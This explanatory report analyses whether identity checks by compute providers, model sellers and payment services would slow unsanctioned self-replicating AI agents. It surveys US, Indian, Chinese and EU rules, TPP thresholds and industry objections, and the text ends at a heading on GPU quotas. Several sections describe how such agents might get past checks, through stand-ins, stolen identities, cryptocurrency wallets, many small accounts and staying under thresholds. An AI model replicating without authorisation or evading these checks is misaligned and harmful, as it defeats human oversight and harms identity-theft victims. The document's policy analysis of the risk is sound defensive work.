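# Customer identification rules for compute and payments, and how much they would slow unsanctioned AI agents

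## What identity checks are and where an AI agent would meet them

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before or during service. They come from banking, where they help catch money laundering and fraud. US banks must keep a written procedure, called a customer identification programme (CIP), for collecting and verifying customers' identities. Researchers have since proposed similar checks for compute providers, the businesses and networks that rent out processors.

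In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) mainly wanted the US government to learn who was training very large AI models and whether foreign militaries were using American chips through the cloud. In a footnote, they also raised the possibility of an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out compute to replicate itself. To address this, they said that anyone obtaining compute should be a legitimate legal entity.

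An AI agent is software in which an AI model carries out long series of actions, such as writing code, browsing and buying services, with little human direction. An unsanctioned agent is one that runs and acquires resources without authorisation from its developer or any responsible operator. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but it judges success in real-world conditions unlikely.

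### What one more copy requires

The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from March 2026, looks at agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. The text files that make one such agent different from another total about 50 kilobytes and take about a second to upload. The agent uses a hosted model, which runs on its seller's machines, and reaches it over the internet through a paid account. A new copy of the agent therefore needs a modest server, the text files and access to an account with a model seller.

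An agent that brings its own model has to move far more data. The model is either open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, or, in a worse case, a proprietary model that the agent has copied out of its developer's systems. The essay estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, at least a million times the size of the text files. A model that large needs several GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) running together. Servers commonly hold eight, and eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a copy with a large model needs roughly one such server. Smaller or compressed models need less.

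The two kinds of agent depend on sellers that can see different things. A company that sells a hosted model receives every request the agent makes. If it recognises the agent and closes the account, every copy that relies on that account stops until it finds another supplier. A company that rents out hardware knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, because it bills by the hour, but it often knows little about what runs on them. Egan and Heim note that some providers sell "confidential compute", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data. So an agent with its own model, though harder to set up, is probably harder to notice afterwards.

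Both kinds need money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent that pays its own way as a simple inequality over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running or calling the model, tools are outside services, cloud is server and storage rental, transactions are payment fees, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. The total can be low. The developer of MiniMax M2.5, a hosted model, reports a running cost of roughly one dollar an hour under certain configurations. An agent that meets the condition is still vulnerable because it depends on a particular host or on an account that required proof of identity to open. If the host shuts down the machine, the agent stops, no matter how much money it has.

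### One purchase, from sign-up to running machine

The steps an AI agent would go through to rent a single eight-GPU server vary by seller, and some sellers skip several of them.

The sign-up page asks for an email address, and the provider usually sends a code there to check that the customer has access to the account. Many providers also ask for a phone number, a name and a country, and a business customer may have to name the company. At this stage the provider has tested only whether its messages arrive, and has accepted the other details without checking them.

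The customer then adds a way to pay, which brings in a second company that may already know who the customer is. If the customer uses a payment card, the bank or card company that issued it identified an account holder at the time, and the compute provider relies on that check without seeing it. With other kinds of payment, the provider can rely less on an earlier check. *Private Again* (2026), a legal article on anonymity and AI agents, observes that agents paying in cryptocurrency or with single-use virtual card numbers are hard to reconcile with the duty to identify the parties to a transaction. A self-custodied wallet, which is a cryptocurrency account controlled only by a private key, is not run by a company that could have checked anyone's identity, although the exchange where someone bought the coins may have done so.

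An account with a working card may still be unable to rent the server. Large clouds usually give new accounts a low quota (a limit on how much they can rent), and the customer has to apply to raise it. The customer may also have to say what the machine is for. This can be the first time an employee reads anything about the customer, and the first step likely to take more than a few minutes. A GPU marketplace, which matches renters with GPUs owned by many different hosts, may not have this step.

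Once the provider starts the machine and hands over the login details, the customer installs software, downloads the model and begins work. A disputed payment or a complaint from a third party may later lead the provider to freeze the account and ask for documents. Egan and Heim propose that providers also watch for usage that does not fit the customer's stated purpose and orders too large for the stated project. The account lifetime is the time from when an account opens until the provider closes it. For an agent that has passed every earlier step, it determines how long the copy runs.

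Getting access to a hosted model takes fewer steps. The customer opens an account, adds a payment method and receives a key that lets software call the model, usually within some limit on spending or speed. But the agent's files still have to be stored on a server, which can mean opening a second account with another seller. *Personality Self-Replicators* accordingly says that hosting services, model sellers and financial services should prepare, and suggests that financial services consider when signs of an agent should trigger stricter KYC.

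Egan and Heim's scheme would have let this purchase through. They proposed thorough checks only for customers whose total use approached the amount needed to train a leading model, and suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. They also set aside compute used to run models rather than train them. One rented server is far below that threshold, so anyone who wants KYC to catch replicating agents has to argue for checks on much smaller customers, with the expense and intrusion this would bring.

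### The levels of checking

Sellers draw on a fairly standard set of checks. The table puts them roughly in order of how much the seller learns.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read messages at this address | Who that is, and how many other addresses they have |
| Phone number | Someone can receive messages or calls on this number | Whether the number is theirs, and whether the phone company knows its subscriber |
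| Payment card | An issuer accepts the charge and has a cardholder on file | Whether the person entering the number is the cardholder |
| Identity document | A document that looks genuine names a particular person | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Live face check | A face matching the document appeared to be in front of the camera | Whether the image was real, and who uses the account afterwards |
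| Company registration with beneficial owner | A company exists and has declared who owns or controls it | Whether the declaration is true, and who gives the instructions |

This order is approximate. A seller that asks for a company registration may not need a camera, and may learn less about the individual applicant than one that runs a face check. Much depends on how thoroughly the seller verifies what it receives. For a strict check, Egan and Heim list proof of incorporation, the directors and senior managers, and a tax number or equivalent. They also list each beneficial owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. They adopt the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The seller would compare all of these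 details with government registries.

Even banks' checks do not always reach the middle of the table. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. The bank then has a "reasonable time" after opening to verify these details. It may check a passport or driving licence, or it may compare the details with a credit bureau's files or a public database without seeing any document. The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, and a compute provider that relies on the bank's check is relying on that belief.

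A stand-in, a person or company that opens an account on behalf of someone who stays hidden, can truthfully pass all six checks in the table. The document is real, the face matches, and the company exists, but the seller does not learn that somebody or something else will use the account.

### Why the banking model expects a person

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1020.100 definitions*, a bank's customer is "a person that opens a new account". When an individual opens an account for someone who lacks legal capacity, such as a child, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is that individual. Software is not a legal person either. By the same logic, the bank would look for the human who opened the account for it, and an unsanctioned agent acting alone has no such human.

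*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, finds the same assumption across KYC and anti-money-laundering frameworks in general. It raises the question of whether, when an agent controls a wallet and transacts independently, the customer is the person who deployed it or the company that provides the model. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes a more basic problem. People prove who they are by something they are, have or know, and all of these are tied to one body that nobody can clone. The review holds that agents satisfy none of these properties. That is slightly overstated, since an agent can know a password. But if a thousand copies of the agent know the same password, it can't identify any one of them.

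Several proposals aim to fill the gap. Under the "Know Your Agent" framework in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm asks who operates an agent, what legal person ultimately stands behind it, what it can do, what it may spend, what evidence ties its actions to instructions, and who can stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would prohibit an agent from replicating unless it registers each copy as it is made. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another. It compares thin identity to KYC and proposes that agents act through a new kind of company with identifiable human owners. These proposals are sensible for agents whose owners want to do business openly. But an unsanctioned agent has no owner to register it, and the proposals would affect it only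 if sellers refused customers who lack the credentials.

The old assumption that a customer is a person with identity documents also has some use here, because a bank that insists on them is a real obstacle to software that has none. Qu and colleagues consider the lack of a natural-person identity a significant barrier to ordinary banking, so they expect such agents to depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Blockchains don't have this barrier because, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains, anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start transacting on one. An agent that does get through a bank's check has probably used a stand-in or someone else's identity, so the name on file would belong to an accomplice or a victim.

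### What a check can do to a growing population

Identity checks can delay a buyer, and the length of the delay depends on how often the buyer must pass them. If a provider takes three days to approve an account and then rents it as many servers as it can pay for, an AI agent waits three days only once. If each account may rent only one server, every new copy of the agent needs another approval, though the agent can file many applications at once so that the waits overlap.

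A quota works differently because a buyer cannot get past it by waiting. It limits what one account can rent, but it limits what one buyer can rent only if the provider notices when several accounts belong to the same buyer. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their business across days and accounts. This practice, known as structuring, later became a crime. Egan and Heim expected compute customers to split their business in the same way and wanted providers to share information, though they noted that US antitrust law might restrict this.

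Identity checks also raise an agent's costs, through fees to stand-ins and prepaid money lost when a provider closes an account. These costs add to the right-hand side of the inequality that Qu and colleagues set out, so an agent with low earnings may no longer break even. The checks burden honest customers and sellers too. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and the training organisation BlueDot points out that linking people's verified names to what they type into an AI system harms their privacy.

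A check also leaves a record, which can be useful later even if it prevents nothing at the time. US banks must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, so investigators who find one unsanctioned copy of an agent can look up the name on the account that paid for it and what else is attached to that name. If the name belongs to a stand-in, they can question that person, but if it was stolen, they may get little beyond a list of other accounts to close.

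None of these checks happen where sellers ignore the rules. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports.

According to Qu and colleagues, a replicating agent's lineage persists if new copies start faster than others shut the old ones down. Delays, ceilings and costs affect how fast copies start, while records mostly affect how fast they are shut down. Qu and colleagues expect that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments will make such agents rarer without ruling them out. How much rarer depends on what sellers of compute and payment services ask for in late 2026. Their checks might delay an unsanctioned agent for days or for months, or might limit the number of its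 copies however long it kept trying.

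## What the law requires of companies that rent out compute

As of December 2026, no general US law requires cloud companies to verify who their ordinary customers are. The government proposed such a requirement in January 2024 but never finalised it. A separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires sellers of advanced chips to ask foreign data centres about their customers, but its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The US measures select customers by nationality or size, and an unsanctioned agent that rents one server can easily fall outside both criteria. India and China have broader identification laws.

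### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and then moved to other rented servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added duties for foreign resellers and called for reports on foreigners who trained large AI models on American clouds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, covered both orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

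The BIS proposal covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. This includes free trials, shares of a machine, whole physical servers and proxy services, but not domain name registration. A provider is any US person, including an individual, who offers such a product. Read literally, the proposal would apply to a hobbyist who rents out a single GPU as well as to Amazon. It would not apply to foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

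The rule probably does not cover companies that sell access to a hosted model either, since their customers send requests to software that the seller has chosen. An agent that relies on a hosted model would therefore encounter the rule only when renting the small server that holds its files, while an agent that runs its own model would encounter it when renting GPUs.

Providers would have to collect the following from every customer:

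- name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

If the customer is a company, providers would collect the same details about each beneficial owner, using the 25% ownership test that Egan and Heim also adopted. BIS decided against asking for national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

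Verification is a separate step, which the proposal requires only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could write its own procedure, with or without documents, as long as it let the provider form a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. US banks already work to this standard. The provider would also have to decide in advance what to do if verification failed, and on what terms a customer could use the account while verification was pending. The proposal would therefore let a provider start a customer's machine before finishing the check.

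The exemption for Americans is the weakest point of the proposal as a barrier to unsanctioned agents. Providers would tell American customers from foreign ones largely by the details customers typed in, and BIS asked the public whether those details would be enough. An account in the name of a real American, whether a willing stand-in or a victim of identity theft, would need no verification unless the provider found a foreign owner behind it or resold part of it abroad. The gap comes from the executive order, which concerns foreign hackers. There would be no reason to exempt Americans from a rule written with AI agents in mind.

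The proposal gives resellers a good deal of attention because BIS worried that foreign companies might buy American cloud capacity and resell it without recording who used it. US resellers would count as providers and need their own customer identification programme, though they could adopt their supplier's. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), a law firm's summary, says US providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers complied. A renter two or three steps down a chain of resellers would therefore still have to identify itself to someone, though this might not always happen in practice.

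Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification duty for their whole business, one type of account or one reseller. They would have to show the Secretary of Commerce that they followed good security practice for deterring abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. For catching unsanctioned agents, giving up identity checks in return for good security practice might be a fair trade, because a provider that watches closely for suspicious behaviour has some chance of noticing an agent with acceptable identity documents, while one that only files copies of passports has very little.

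The remaining parts of the proposal would have little effect on a small renter. One would let the Secretary forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a particular country, after an investigation into malicious use. Another would make providers report foreign customers whose transactions could produce a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. That duty applies to training, so an agent that rents a server to run a finished model would not trigger it.

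BIS has not made the rule final. US providers had no binding duty to verify customers in spring 2026, and there is no sign that this has changed. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a presidential notice on the government site govinfo, which still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under the national emergency on cyberattacks. The revoked order was the basis for the reports on AI training and the explicit duty to police foreign resellers, although the surviving order does mention people who sublet cloud services. BIS could still require providers to verify foreign customers, which is the core of the proposal. But it expected to give them up to a year to comply, so even a final rule in January 2027 might not bind them until early 2028.

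US sanctions law forbids cloud companies from serving certain people and governments, which gives them a reason to compare customers' names with official lists. This check shows whether a name is on a list, but not whether it is the customer's real name. Providers mostly ask for other information by choice or because a payment company asks for it.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The second American instrument began with export controls. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. BIS had accepted this in an earlier advisory opinion, writing that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The law firm WilmerHale quotes the opinion in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In *Remote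 Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites reports that Chinese users were renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

BIS responded in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

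The central provision requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on within a foreign country, knowing that the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate figure is the total for a group of chips. The companies in question are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose.

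An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads. The rule adds these sites together even if the links between them are purely digital. Katten notes that it also covers customers elsewhere that train models for companies from the restricted countries or provide models to them. The rule still applies after the sale, so an operator that later starts serving such companies above the threshold needs its own licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November.

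What makes this a customer-identification rule is the meaning BIS gives to "knowledge". In export law a seller knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. The new rule sets out how a chip seller can show that it lacked such knowledge. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The seller obtains information about the checks that the foreign data centre runs on its own customers.
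2. Those checks have to cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
3. If the data centre declines to give enough information, or is unable to, the seller must treat this as a warning sign.
4. Unless the seller resolves the warning before going ahead, BIS presumes that it knew of a prohibited use.

Under the older approach, a seller that asked few questions might hope to claim later that it didn't know who was renting the chips. Under the presumption, a data centre that can't identify its large customers may have trouble buying chips at all. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must also tell the recipient about the threshold, so the data centre's operator can't easily plead ignorance either.

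The rule has one exception, for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products for an online shop. A different part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US. That part depends on where the hardware goes, regardless of who rents it.

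It is uncertain whether the rule will survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had argued for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then acted without it. BIS also claims that a 2023 regulation already required licences where a company from a restricted country used more than half of a data centre's total compute. National Law Review is openly sceptical of this claim, which would make unlawful some past arrangements that the industry had thought were allowed.

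### What the threshold means in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore exceeds the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review worked out the equivalent for other hardware, since BIS had not.

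| Hardware | Approximate TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low by the standards of the AI industry. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and has now formally withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. But the new threshold is high compared with what an agent would need to copy itself. A server with eight H200 chips, which is about what a copy running a large model needs, has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, or about 1% of the threshold. A newer server with eight B300 chips has 432,000, or 3.6%, and could hold a much larger model.

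So 94 copies on H200 servers would fit under the threshold in a single data centre, even if all of them counted towards it. Most would not, because the rule adds up only the compute that goes to companies from the restricted countries. Software has no headquarters, so if it rents through a stand-in, the stand-in's headquarters determine whether the compute counts. BIS would not count compute rented through a shell company in Estonia with an Estonian owner. The rule's text also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A thousand copies on a thousand American servers would use more than ten times the threshold, and the rule would not require anyone to check who was renting them.

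The rule could still make it harder to rent compute anonymously abroad. A foreign data centre has to know something about who owns its customers to show that it is under the limit, and identifying every customer may be the easiest way to satisfy a chip supplier. Katten advises operators to screen customers and their beneficial owners, and warns that an opaque reseller or broker could bring a facility within the rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s would exceed the limit if companies from restricted countries used about 8% of them, so having many large customers it knows nothing about would be risky.

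A data centre operator can probably accept small anonymous accounts. Even if it treats every anonymous renter as a Chinese company, it stays under the limit as long as those renters and its known Chinese customers together use fewer than 758 H100s. It is unclear whether suppliers and BIS will accept that reasoning, and how the compute should be counted. The rule refers to access for "companies", which suggests a single total, but Katten recommends tracking each customer group's compute against the threshold. If BIS counts by group, a data centre could host any number of small anonymous accounts, provided that they really were unconnected. A facility with fewer than 758 H100s in total stays under the limit either way, unless it is linked to others. Many of the small hosts that rent out GPUs through marketplaces are in that position.

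### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is the statute that BIS had wanted. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS, which already regulates the shipment of controlled items, could then also require licences for remote access to them and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House version would cover remote access only if the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

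The Senate bill, which IAPS compares with the House bill, covers only infrastructure as a service. It would apply to a company that trained its model on rented bare machines, but not if the company used a managed platform instead. IAPS recommends adding such platforms. The House bill appears to go much further and include software that customers use over the internet, which could give BIS authority over access to hosted models.

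That possibility has some precedent. IAPS reports that the Commerce Secretary sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence to export or release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing controls over military and intelligence users, and IAPS finds it unclear whether it covered people who only used the models online. Anthropic evidently thought it did, because it shut off access at the application. A standing power of this kind could require sellers of hosted models to establish their customers' nationality. Knowing a customer's nationality would still reveal little about whether the customer was a person or an agent.

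The Senate text also covers only a "foreign person of concern", which means the government of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, an entity based in one of those countries, or a person under the jurisdiction of one. An unsanctioned agent has no nationality, so the seller would classify it by whatever name was on the account.

The Act has not become law, as WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November. After the House vote it went to the Senate Banking Committee, where The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it in the spring. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Some of its substance may still become law, because *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH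 Act, is also specific to China. It would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

### Identification laws in India, China and Europe

India's law comes closest to covering a single purchase by an agent. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies, sellers of virtual private servers (slices of a shared machine) and VPN services, which hide a user's internet address. These companies must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, and the email and internet addresses used at sign-up. They must also record the internet addresses they allotted to the customer, the customer's ownership pattern and the purpose of the hire. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

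The Indian directions require more information than the American proposal and exempt fewer people. They have no minimum size and apply to Indian customers as well as foreigners. They also require providers to collect the customer's reason for using the service, which is not in the 2024 proposal's basic list. The main uncertainty is what "validated" means, since the directions largely leave the method to the provider. A company could say it had validated a customer's details by matching the name to a government document or by sending a code to a phone, and an agent would find the phone check much easier to pass.

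China's real-name rules are older and rest on several laws. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, companies that provide network access, domain registration, telephone service, messaging or online publishing must obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who will not give them. The law does not name cloud computing, and whether a rented server counts as network access is debatable. The broader Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires businesses in telecommunications, the internet, finance and several other sectors to verify customers' identities and turn away anyone whose identity is unclear. Because the real-name rules also cover telephone numbers, a customer in China may have to pass an identity check to get a phone number before reaching the cloud company's sign-up page.

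The European Union has no general rule requiring companies that rent out compute to identify their customers. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It does require verified customer details for domain name registration. The AI Act places obligations on those who develop, sell or deploy AI systems, but does not require cloud companies to identify their customers.

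The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces above a certain size to collect identity and payment details from traders who sell to consumers. The rule protects buyers from dishonest sellers. If a GPU marketplace fell under it, the marketplace would have to identify the GPUs' owners but could leave renters, including AI agents, anonymous.

The United Kingdom's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 treat cloud services much as EU law does. Providers must secure their systems and report major incidents, but the regulations do not require them to identify their customers.

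These differences limit what any one country can achieve. An agent isn't tied to a country, so it can open an account with any seller that accepts its payment and whose own policies allow it. A strict rule in India therefore mostly determines which machines the agent uses. It would affect the total number the agent could rent only if similar rules covered enough of the world's GPUs.

### Egan and Heim's threshold, applied to small rentals

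Egan and Heim's scheme came a few months before the American proposal and was in some ways more ambitious. The government and industry would agree on a threshold and adjust it as the technology changed. Compute providers above the threshold would keep records on their customers and report high-risk ones. The government would hire the staff and build the expertise to run the scheme. It would also persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules, since customers could otherwise rent compute abroad.

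They saw an advantage in customer checks over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer receives and cut off access at any time. A chip that has left the country is hard to get back, and its owner can use it for anything. A provider can limit or cut off an agent on one rented server as well as a company training a frontier model, but it is hard to decide which customers to check.

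A threshold works well for frontier training because such training is hard to conceal by splitting it up. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, so they generally sit close together, and a single customer usually pays for them. Copies of an agent don't need to be connected this way. Each can run on its own server, rented from a different seller under a different name, so the number of copies can grow without any one account getting larger.

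If an eight-GPU server rents for $20,000 a month, a customer with one server would need 2,500 months, or more than 200 years, to spend $50 million, which is Egan and Heim's starting level. A population of 2,500 copies, each on its own server, would spend that much in a month, though each account would look like a small business's.

Updating the threshold would probably widen the gap. The largest training runs have grown since 2023, so the threshold would have to rise to cover only the largest runs. Meanwhile, developers keep getting the same ability out of smaller models, which reduces the hardware that a copy needs.

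Lowering the threshold to a single eight-GPU server would cover the purchase, but it would also cover purchases by a great many university groups, start-ups and hobbyists. The main attraction of Egan and Heim's scheme was that it left such people alone. The lower threshold would still miss agents that use a hosted model and so need no GPUs. To cover them, the threshold would have to fall to the price of an ordinary web server, which would include nearly everyone who rents computing power.

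The alternative is to keep a higher threshold and apply it to all of one buyer's accounts combined. The November 2026 rule does something similar by grouping companies under their ultimate parent. That works for a Chinese technology group because company registers and annual reports show who owns what. Accounts in the names of unrelated stand-ins have no common parent, so the provider would have to connect them by other signs, such as a shared payment source or internet address. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect both. Comparing these records across competing providers would be harder because of the possible antitrust limits that Egan and Heim noted.

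A third option would be to set the threshold by rental time as well as size. Many honest customers rent GPUs for only a few hours or days, whereas a copy of an agent would try to keep running, so a provider could ask for proper identification once an account had kept a GPU server running for, say, a month. But companies that run AI services for their own customers also keep servers running for months, so they would all have to pass the check, and an agent could move to a new account before the month was up.

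### The objections of the industry

Trade associations opposed the 2024 proposal, among them the i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, the US Chamber of Commerce, and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). Their objections concerned evasion, cost, privacy and vague scope. The government had already heard much of this in 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. BIS summarised those comments in the 2024 proposal and answered some of them.

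Several earlier commenters said that identity rules would fail because skilled hackers know how to get past them. BIS did not really dispute that some would succeed. It defended the rule more on the grounds that investigators lose track of attackers who change servers quickly, and that a reseller without records has nothing to hand over when a court orders it to. On this view, a rule that some attackers evade can still help to find others. The argument applies only partly to AI agents, because a record under a stolen name may not lead to an accomplice, though it can still connect copies of an agent that share some detail.

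Most commenters expected compliance to be a burden, and BIS conceded that it would be for at least some providers. Providers told BIS that their practices varied but that they normally required an email address and a method of payment. BIS concluded that many already had most of the information it wanted. It tried to limit the remaining burden by letting each provider design its own procedure according to its risks, and by dropping the national identification number from the information required. This flexibility makes compliance cheaper but the rule's effect harder to predict, because an agent would presumably encounter the most lenient procedure as often as the strictest. A large cloud provider can spread the cost of a verification system over millions of accounts, but a person renting out four GPUs cannot, and might stop renting them out or ignore the rule.

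The privacy objection is stronger for a rule aimed at agents than for the one BIS proposed. BIS wanted providers to collect names, payment details and internet addresses from everyone, including Americans, to find out which customers were foreign. It asked whether providers should then securely delete the data of accounts that only Americans owned and used, and it maintained that the rule was compatible with European data-protection law. To work against agents, a rule would have to drop the exemption for Americans and require providers to verify them too. Providers would also have to keep the records for some time, since a link between two copies of an agent may emerge only months later. Every step that makes the rule more useful against agents gives more companies more personal data about innocent customers. Thieves will steal some of that data, which could help other agents open accounts.

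The complaint about scope has merit. In 2021 some commenters wanted a narrow definition that would exclude companies selling managed platforms or finished software, while others wanted the broadest possible one. BIS chose a broad definition of infrastructure that includes proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. It also asked for comments on what else the definition might cover. A company in these businesses could reasonably wonder whether it had to check foreign customers' identities. A narrower rule for servers with powerful GPUs would be clearer and cheaper. It would cover agents that run their own models but not those that call a hosted model, so it would need a companion rule for model sellers.

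Commenters also warned that foreign customers would switch to providers in other countries, especially if the Secretary used the power to restrict whole groups of foreigners. Events in India lend this some support. After CERT-In issued its directions in 2022, several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country and kept serving Indian customers from abroad. VPN companies had more reason than most to leave because they sell privacy, and a data centre full of GPUs is much harder to move than a few rented servers. But a customer who dislikes one provider's questions can try another the same day, and software that fills in sign-up forms by itself can do so with almost no effort.

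## What large clouds and sellers of hosted models check

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds. A new customer can usually open an account with any of them in a few minutes without showing an identity document. Renting a GPU takes longer, because the provider first has to raise a quota that often starts at zero. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell hosted models, ask some customers for a passport or similar document, but only for certain uses.

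### Opening a cloud account

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address. The customer then gives a phone number and enters a code sent to it. AWS calls this step "identity verification", although it checks only the phone number. The customer may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. AWS typically activates the account within minutes, but can take up to 24 hours.

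India is an exception, because Amazon checks documents there to comply with the CERT-In directions. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, customers with an Indian contact or billing address get no access until they pass the check. An individual can use a tax card, voter card or driving licence, and a business can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document's number is valid and that the name matches. The customer must also select a main purpose for the account, and a company must name a director or another senior manager.

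Amazon already has a working document check in India but leaves it out of the ordinary sign-up elsewhere, presumably because the law doesn't require it there and every extra step puts some customers off. Even the Indian procedure has no face check, so somebody with another person's documents might pass.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also asks new customers for a phone number and a payment card. Google sometimes asks for documents after the account is open. In *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student describes applying for a single GPU and receiving an automated request for government identification the next day. He sent his documents and Google confirmed his identity within minutes, but he still did not get the GPU.

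### How GPU quotas work

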